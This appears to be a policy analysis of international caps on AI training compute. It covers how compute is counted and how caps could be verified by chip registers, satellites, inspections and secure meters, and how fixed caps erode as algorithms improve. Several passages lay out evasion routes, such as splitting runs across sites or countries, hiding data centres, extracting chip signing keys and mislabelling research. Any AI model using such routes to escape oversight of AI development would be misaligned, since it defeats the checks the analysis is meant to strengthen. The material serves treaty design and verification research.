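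Industry and its critics disagree most about failed runs. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from a body of leading AI developers, excludes discarded versions of a model and recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises these exclusions and proposes counting all of a project's compute, apart from existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The industry's rule on failed runs seems acceptable for a cap on the most capable model, since an abandoned model poses little danger once its developer deletes it. Parties worried about the pace of research would have more reason to count everything.

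Distillation can produce a capable model with little counted compute if the count leaves out the larger model, or teacher, that it learns from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of its teacher's training compute. Under a cap, a company couldn't get round the limit just by training a bigger teacher first, because the teacher's own run would also have to comply. The gap would remain for teachers that finished training before the agreement began, and for a series of models that each learn from the last.

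The rule for counting merged models can change a total tenfold. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture of experts, the result counts as 10^26 FLOP on a plain reading of the European Commission's guidelines. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, or 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that joining models creates many new abilities. They accept that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute.

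Fine-tuning by another company also raises the question of who is responsible. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, eleven times the treaty draft's limit on post-training. Fine-tuning can also take less compute than the usual formula suggests, because frozen parameters need about four operations per token instead of six.

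Together, these rules can change a developer's total several-fold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP on its final run, 2 × 10^24 on generating private data and 5 × 10^24 on failed experiments. It also distils from a teacher model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The European guidelines count only the final run and the private data, so the total is 8 × 10^24, below the EU's trigger. Adding the experiments raises it to 1.3 × 10^25, and adding the teacher as well raises it to 4.3 × 10^25.

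### Compute used to answer questions

A count of training compute leaves out inference. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is about 74 billion operations for DeepSeek-V3. A user could ask for 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at a problem the model usually fails, and keep the best. That would take about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the training compute, and might solve the problem without changing the training count.

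Across all users, the compute used to run a model is much larger. DeepSeek-V3 would match its pretraining compute after generating about 44 trillion tokens, which would take six weeks at a trillion tokens a day. Adding this compute to the training total wouldn't help, because a popular model would then breach the cap just by having many customers.

Recent work measures the effect mostly in test scores instead of FLOP. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had extra training in reasoning and more time to think. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the longer thinking, and it is only a best guess that o1 was built on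 GPT-4o. Even so, the gains suggest that training compute is a much weaker guide to a model's abilities than it once was. Access to tools such as web search and coding software improves those abilities further without additional training.

### How large the errors are

A cooperative developer knows its token counts, active parameters and chip-hours. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. That margin seems realistic once the parties have agreed what counts, since the three totals for DeepSeek-V3 span about 26% and the two for Llama 3.1 about 7%. With that margin, a reported figure below 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be safely under a cap of 10^25, and one above about 1.4 × 10^25 would be safely over it. Reviewers couldn't be sure about figures in between.

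An outsider can more realistically expect to estimate training compute to within a factor of two in either direction, provided the developer has published something about its hardware or its data. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and the results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. They also cite earlier work in which the methods agreed to within a factor of two even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend assuming 30% utilisation for a language model when nobody has reported it, while the European Commission assumes 50% in one worked example. That example, a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% and 3.9 × 10^23 at 30%.

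Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two methods' estimates, an average that falls closer to the lower figure. This is probably the wrong choice for checking a cap, since an underestimate could hide a breach.

If a developer publishes neither its chip-hours nor its token count, an estimate of its training compute could easily be off by a factor of three or more, because the usual range of utilisation alone spans that much. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, even a twofold error could put the date when a country's largest run passed the cap about six months too early or too late.

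## Checking a declared compute figure

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes two questions for company audits: whether the computing that auditors can see went where the company claims, and whether the company uses any computing that they can't see. The same questions apply to countries. A government could, for example, report accurately on ten data centres and leave out an eleventh.

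The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties that reviewers could verify now or in the near future. Reviewers are much closer to being able to verify the amount than the allocation. They can learn a fair bit about how many chips a country has without entering a building, but to learn what the chips did, they need records or machines that companies guard closely.

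### Tracing the chips

The least intrusive check starts with production and sales records. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, so a reviewer could compare a country's declaration with their records and TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s working together could exceed the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, in under a month. Nobody is likely to have that many hidden in one place, but sales records alone put only a loose upper limit on what a country could be running. They are also little help in locating the chips. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of them, although it looked only for large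 sites.

A chip register would track each chip from the factory to its destruction. In an April 2026 study of 20 ways to govern AI hardware, Ansari classes registers as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new science. Analyzing customs data is a rougher substitute that is possible today. Koopmanschap and Barten think a register backed by controls on transfers and factories would be enough for new chips, since governments could halt production at the few factories involved if tracking failed. For chips already sold, the register would depend on owners declaring them.

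The chips could also help confirm their own location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the main weakness as the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

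### Looking from outside

Reviewers can search for undeclared sites by satellite without the country's consent. They look mostly for cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. For each site size, the table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description and the time a site would need to reach three of the proposed caps, assuming it runs H100s at half their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
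|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |

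Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Satellites would therefore be reasonably useful for checking a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but of very little use for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which a site with no more cooling equipment than a supermarket could exceed in about three weeks.

The 10 MW boundary comes from one open study, in which an image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the results also depend on nobody trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

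Electricity records help if the local utility cooperates. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for spotting large clusters of chips, but power data alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

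### Checking what the chips did

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, hardware and network use for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, although they don't cover companies that run their own data centres. Software can also classify jobs from signs such as power use and memory traffic. In one set of tests, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the customers were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it on disguised jobs.

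Scher and Thiergart suggest that a site could show it kept to a cap through what they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what every chip did, outsiders check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a prohibited run. About 2,300 H100s at half speed can perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so a site with 100,000 of them must account for nearly 98% of its chip-hours over that period before a reviewer can rule out a run of that size. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the figure is 99.8%.

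An outsider could test the register by repeating part of the training. The developer saves snapshots of the model as it trains, and the checker reruns a few stretches to see whether each leads from one snapshot to the next. Both sides must trust the data centre used for the rerun not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" between rival states. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a check that reveals less about the model, comparing the electric current a chip draws with a reference for the declared job. It also examines what happens when the reference is incomplete or corrupt, which is likely when the party under review helps to supply it.

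Inspectors can start without any of this technology by counting chips, installing cameras, interviewing staff and confirming that machines the operator describes as switched off stay off. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for missing technical tools. Ansari agrees that inspections are ready now, but they take a lot of labour and can't cover everything continuously. The most demanding form, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, isn't yet practical.

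Inspectors could also limit what a group of chips can do. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text of users' questions and the answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train with chips outside the group. They think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any of the company's code.

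Mechanisms built into the chips would in principle give the most direct count of compute used. The counters already in H100s are a poor basis for a treaty, because their designers meant them for debugging and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and another four years for enough chips to carry it. If work began at the end of 2026, secure meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough to make secure meters a requirement only until sometime between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little time.

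A separate secure processor attached to existing chips might arrive sooner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. Seventeen months later, Ansari found that nobody had built the leading design or tested it against physical attack. A state laboratory could probably defeat a single chip, but defeating thousands would be hugely expensive, so Ansari would accept imperfect security if tampering left marks that inspectors could find.

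Ansari's main conclusion is that the tools a treaty most needs, including secure meters and proofs of training, are generally the least ready, with the important exception of physical inspection. A treaty that began now would therefore have to rely more on access than on technology. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that pausing training today would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later allow the centres to reopen.

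A cap that allows some training may be harder to check than a complete pause. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, Lui (2026) describes checking a FLOP limit as arguably more technically demanding than checking that chips only run permitted models. Any training violates a pause, but a reviewer checking a cap also has to establish how large each run was and whether two runs were really one.

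### Training spread over several sites

Training methods that need less bandwidth let groups of chips work separately for longer before combining their results. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with them.

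Any check that treats each building separately can miss a large training project split into smaller runs. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the research organisation RAND found that a developer could in theory conceal a project of that size by splitting it into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP. Each run would look unremarkable, and separate cloud companies would be unlikely to notice the connection unless they shared information.

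An agreement could make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart expect unrestricted companies to keep using a few enormous data centres because that is efficient. A government secretly breaking a treaty would have a reason to spread the work out despite the inefficiency. They conclude that monitoring may have to cover fairly small data centres, and they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. A chip register can be used to total a country's chips wherever they are, but it won't show which ones were used together.

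A run could also be split between countries, and a stocktake based on national reports might then miss it. Suppose two countries each contribute 6 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model. Each could truthfully report that no run on its territory exceeded 10^25 FLOP, even though the model used 1.2 × 10^25 in total. The parties would need to identify runs jointly and add up the compute that every country supplied to a model.

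### A limit on the share used for research

Most of these methods check how much computing a party did. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead focuses on the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. Under its proposal, companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, called verified compute allocation disclosures, and would then keep that share below a cap.

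The company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, type of chip, time and user. For research jobs, it also includes the code, the datasets and links to any further jobs they start. When a model answers questions, the log records the model, how much text it handled and whether the results are used in later training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

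The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much of its hardware sat idle. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs by purpose. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure, which the company publishes perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure includes the totals, the company's methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen would first put it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to documents with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

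They illustrate the result with an invented company before and after it reallocates its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

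The first two rows count towards the cap, so the company's share falls from 66% to 20%. Work counts if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define this precisely. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a fuller definition, and they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. If that definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development. This would make the figure easier to audit but weaken a company's incentive to spend compute on safety.

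In each disclosure, the company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, the chance that the sample would include no misclassified projects is about 4%. If a twentieth did, the chance would be 21%. The sample should therefore reveal large misclassifications, provided the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for readers to recognise them. It can't reveal compute that was never logged.

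### Where a year's delay comes from

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly speeds it up) by about a year. They aren't very confident in any particular detail, and they think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

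The estimate depends on how far research slows when it has less compute. A formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses for a different purpose, gives an idea of the size of the effect:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the invented company cut its research share from 66% to 15% and its labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about (15/66)^0.45, or 51%, of its former speed. After two years, the company would be about a year behind. That is close to Larsen and Dean's figure, but it is only a rough check, because small changes to the assumptions change the result a lot. With an exponent of 0.2 for compute instead of 0.45, progress would slow by only about a quarter. If AI systems did much of the research, the cap would slow progress more than the formula suggests,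 because the compute they run on also counts towards the 15%.

Under a 15% cap, the company would regain its original amount of research compute once its total compute had grown to 4.4 times its original size, which would take a little over two years if the total doubled every year. The January start left only about six weeks after publication to build the logging and auditing systems.

Tadepalli's post gives some independent support for restricting research compute. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have expanded its research compute to keep up with its more productive researchers, and that AI's share falls below half once this is taken into account. If that is right, compute contributed more to the acceleration than METR's figure implies.

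The main alternative to a compute cap is the delay that Lifland and colleagues suggested, which limits automated research to older models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap about as good as the delay or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since the cap slows research immediately and the delay has longer-lasting benefits. The delay wouldn't avoid the auditing problem, because, as Lifland points out, an auditor would still have to check that no hidden chips were running newer models.

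### What the audit error allows

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong incentive to evade it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. They worry most about computing done outside the company's own records and capabilities research done under another label. Either could happen without anyone deciding to lie, if staff under pressure keep resolving doubtful cases in the company's favour.

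An error of 6% could mean 6 percentage points of the company's total compute or 6% of the share it reports, and the difference matters a great deal near a 15% cap.

| Meaning of a 6% error | Report shows compliance | Report doesn't settle it | Report shows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percentage points of total compute | Below 9% | 9% to 21% | Above 21% |
| 6% of the reported share | Below 14.2% | 14.2% to 16.0% | Above 16.0% |

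On the first reading, a company that reports 14% might be using 20%. Three companies all reporting 14% wouldn't make the result any more reliable, because companies near a cap all have a reason to underestimate their use, so their errors won't cancel out. The parties could require reports below 9% to ensure that actual use stays below 15%, but honest companies would then lose two fifths of the research compute the agreement allows them.

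An error of this size is tolerable for a cap on research shares. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that used 21% instead of 15% would make progress about 16% faster, so the parties would lose some of the delay they had agreed on, but not most of it. The same error matters much more for a cap on single training runs. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 6% of the compute is 6,000 chips, which could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. An audit accurate enough to hold a company near its research share could therefore miss a run more than twice the size of a 10^25 FLOP cap.

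## Correcting a fixed compute cap for gains in algorithmic efficiency

As algorithmic efficiency rises, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit more capable models every year. Researchers express this as effective compute, the FLOP in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then t years after the parties set a cap of C FLOP, the largest permitted run is worth

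effective compute = C × g^t

in base-year FLOP. To hold the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap by the same factor:

falling cap = C × g^(−t)

If g is 3, a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would match a base-year run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 9 × 10^24 after two. It would match a base-year run of 10^26 once 3^t reached 100, which takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. Other values of g give very different answers.

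| Yearly gain g | Compute needed halves every | Time until a 10^24 run matches a base-year 10^26 run | Falling cap after 2 years | Falling cap after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 13 months | 7.2 years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 2 years | 10^22 | 10^19 |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^15 |

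A falling cap soon becomes hard to verify. At g = 3, it would fall to 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years, an amount that the largest cluster left unmonitored by the treaty draft could perform in about a week. At g = 60, the cap after five years would equal just over a second of computation on a single H100. Gains that fast could hardly last five years, but the table shows how strongly the cap depends on g.

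Forecasters often combine efficiency with other trends. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for efficiency, and rounds the result down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. The correction g should include only the efficiency gain, because a cap on single runs already stops cheaper chips and bigger budgets from enlarging the largest run.

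### Why estimates of g disagree

The standard estimate of past efficiency gains comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That makes g about 2.7 (range 1.8 to 6.3). This study's uncertainty alone means that a 10^24 run could match the old 10^26 run anywhere from two and a half to eight years after the start.

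Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced those gains. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Multiplying the separate savings suggested a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, but the saving from all the improvements together was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' history implies a 22,000-fold saving.

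Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a 352-fold advantage at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Correcting how developers divided compute between a larger model and more data brought a second gain that depends on scale. With both gains included, the total for 2012 to 2023 comes to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. But the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the biggest multipliers depend on a long extrapolation.

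If a gain depends on scale, g also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the advantage over those stays at about twofold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the assumption behind effective compute, which is that multiplying FLOP by an efficiency gain works only if the gain is the same at every scale. A treaty would therefore need to fix a baseline, and the sensible one is the best set of methods in use when the cap takes effect.

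Studies of newer models have produced much higher figures. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives published estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The highest comes from a December 2025 analysis of models released since 2023, which tracked over time the smallest training run to have reached each of several scores on a set of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the scores and 16-fold at the median.

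Critics pointed out that results for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is a bad sign for any method. Some of the starting points were models such as Grok 3, whose developer may have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowered the average from about 60-fold to 44-fold, though the median stayed at 16-fold. Newer models are also more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is a shift to inference. These are good reasons to distrust the 60-fold average, but they don't support the 3-fold estimate, which one of the critics also thought too low for this kind of progress.

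The analysis measured catch-up, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Catch-up includes gains from better post-training and distillation, whereas Ho and colleagues' history covers only pretraining. A treaty's parties would probably see fast catch-up in the first years, when companies under the cap could still distil large models trained before it. If nobody trained larger ones, progress from distillation should gradually run out.

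Other estimates from 2026 are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. That estimate comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on difficult science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it reflects the cost of using models more than the cost of training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year.

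A more sceptical account, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018 to core algorithms other than the Transformer itself. Its example is nanochat, which matches GPT-2's performance and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The post suggests that this 600-fold fall might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware, 5-fold from better algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two clearly reduce the FLOP required. Together they give a 40-fold reduction in seven years, or a g of about 1.7. The breakdown is a rough guess by someone who has never trained a language model, but it shows how a large fall in cost can go with a modest g.

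For planning, a g between 2 and 10 seems reasonable for the first few years, though it could be higher. If the parties left a 10^24 FLOP cap unchanged for two years, the largest permitted run would then be equivalent to between 4 × 10^24 and 10^26 base-year FLOP. A yardstick based on prediction loss would avoid part of this problem, because a model's loss already reflects gains in pretraining efficiency.

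### Caps well below the frontier

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 1/300 of a recent frontier run, and the usual estimates of g may be too high for runs that small. Frontier developers gained efficiency when they adopted the Transformer, and gained more as they trained larger models, because the Transformer helps more at larger scale. A developer held at a fixed amount of compute would get only the first gain.

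Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies this using a different version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew at its historical rate, but it would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had been held at 10^18 FLOP, which makes g about 1.9. Almost all of that slower progress came from the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't repeat. A developer starting with today's methods and a fixed amount of compute could therefore improve even more slowly.

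Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than the usual threefold estimate implies. A plan called AI 2040 would do the opposite, letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought expects this approach to disappoint because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements more obvious, so researchers would need less skill and effort to find them.

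The evidence for this optimism about caps is mostly about pretraining. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but nobody has measured by how much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also gives some reason for caution. It finds that compute mattered most at the frontier, where the compute behind the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5- to 11-fold increase in compute. But among smaller models, which are the kind developers would be left working on under a low cap, shared methods and companies' private ones explained much more of the improvement.

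Scale dependence also makes a country's departure from the agreement more dangerous. An improvement that triples effective compute at the cap might multiply it by far more in a run a hundred times larger. A country that had spent five years improving its methods at 10^24 FLOP and then trained at 10^26 could increase its effective compute more than a hundredfold when it left. Reviewers who looked only at runs under the cap wouldn't see that potential gain building up.

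### Whether a cap would slow the research

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might reduce g as well as limit individual models. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various limits.

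Even very tight limits would have allowed many of the 36 algorithmic innovations. Capping total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

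The draft treaty would be looser than either of those limits. It caps each training run, so a laboratory could do any number of small experiments, and it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The cap might restrict later research more, because the FLOP required for innovations that used a significant amount of compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 by 2028. Even then, a team could spread 10^24 FLOP over a hundred experiments that each complied with the cap.

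The published papers leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed an idea in larger models, so the research used more compute than they show. But researchers with little compute would plan their experiments more carefully than these papers required. Barnett thinks scarcity might even push them towards methods suited to small training runs, which would be a problem for a treaty that relies on small runs being harmless.

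A cap could also stop researchers from recognising a good idea. The correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data made almost no difference in small runs and became valuable only in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover. The Transformer, however, clearly beat the LSTM even in experiments that used little compute. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which seems right for ideas like the Transformer but less certain for ideas that help only at scale.

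### Restricting the research as well

The draft by Scher, Barnett and colleagues would directly restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international office would classify restricted research as controlled (monitored) or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

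Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They worry about sudden efficiency gains as well as the steady yearly one. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues also worry that a different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods.

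To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions of people know the basics, but they think monitoring is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Barnett's 2026 paper lists several ways the restrictions could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refuse monitoring, or governments might refuse to admit inspectors to secret programmes. AI systems that can do the research themselves would make tracking people much less useful. New methods are also almost impossible to take back once known.

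Forethought's argument weakens the case for these restrictions but doesn't remove it. At g = 1.9, a 10^24 cap still permits a hundredfold gain in about seven years, and Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last for decades if necessary. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That may be too pessimistic if scale dependence is as strong as it looks. But over ten years or more, the parties would have to limit research, keep lowering the cap or accept more capable models.

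### How a fixed trigger ages

A trigger also becomes outdated because more models pass it as budgets grow, even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass. They projected the world's total AI computing, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations, with the 90% range in brackets.

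| Models trained above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, and the actual count was 24. This was a fairly easy test, because Kumar and Manning published in April 2025 and had set the largest run of 2024 to its known size. By then, about 30 models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26. An undated Epoch AI list has 33 disclosed models above 10^25, just inside the forecast range for the end of 2025. The list leaves out undisclosed models, so it doesn't show that the forecast was too high. Epoch AI's projection of around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and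 Manning's median of 24.

This growth is a good reason for a regulator to raise a trigger, but gains in efficiency are a good reason for the parties to lower a cap. If an agreement uses the same number for both purposes, every revision will make it worse for one of those purposes. The parties should set and revise the two figures separately.

Kumar and Manning also consider a trigger that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would suit an office with a fixed budget. The trigger would make no sense as a cap, because the limit would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model. It would also be a poor guide to danger if smaller models could do what frontier models did a few years before.

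### Revising the cap

The simplest rule is a fixed schedule. The parties might agree to cut the cap to a third of its level each year, on the assumption that g is 3. No country could then block a reduction by refusing to vote for it, and companies could plan ahead. The weakness is that the error compounds if the assumption is wrong:

effective compute at the scheduled cap = C × (actual g ÷ assumed g)^t

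If the actual g were 10, then after two years the largest permitted run would be equivalent to one at 11 times the original cap, despite the reductions. If g were 1.9, the cap after five years would be about a tenth of what it needed to be. A schedule also can't respond to a sudden advance like the Transformer. The reductions would affect national pledges too. If a country had pledged to stay below half the original cap, the new cap would fall below that level in less than eight months.

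An expert panel could adjust the cap as new evidence appears. Under the treaty draft, a technical body can propose a new threshold without reopening the treaty. In an emergency, its director can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council would begin with the United States and China, and either could veto the change. If they disagree, the old threshold stays in force and allows more capable models each month as algorithms improve. They could easily disagree, because a government that wanted a looser cap could cite credible estimates of g below 2, while one that wanted a tighter cap could cite estimates above 10. It would help to reverse the default, so that the cap falls on a schedule unless the council agrees to stop it.

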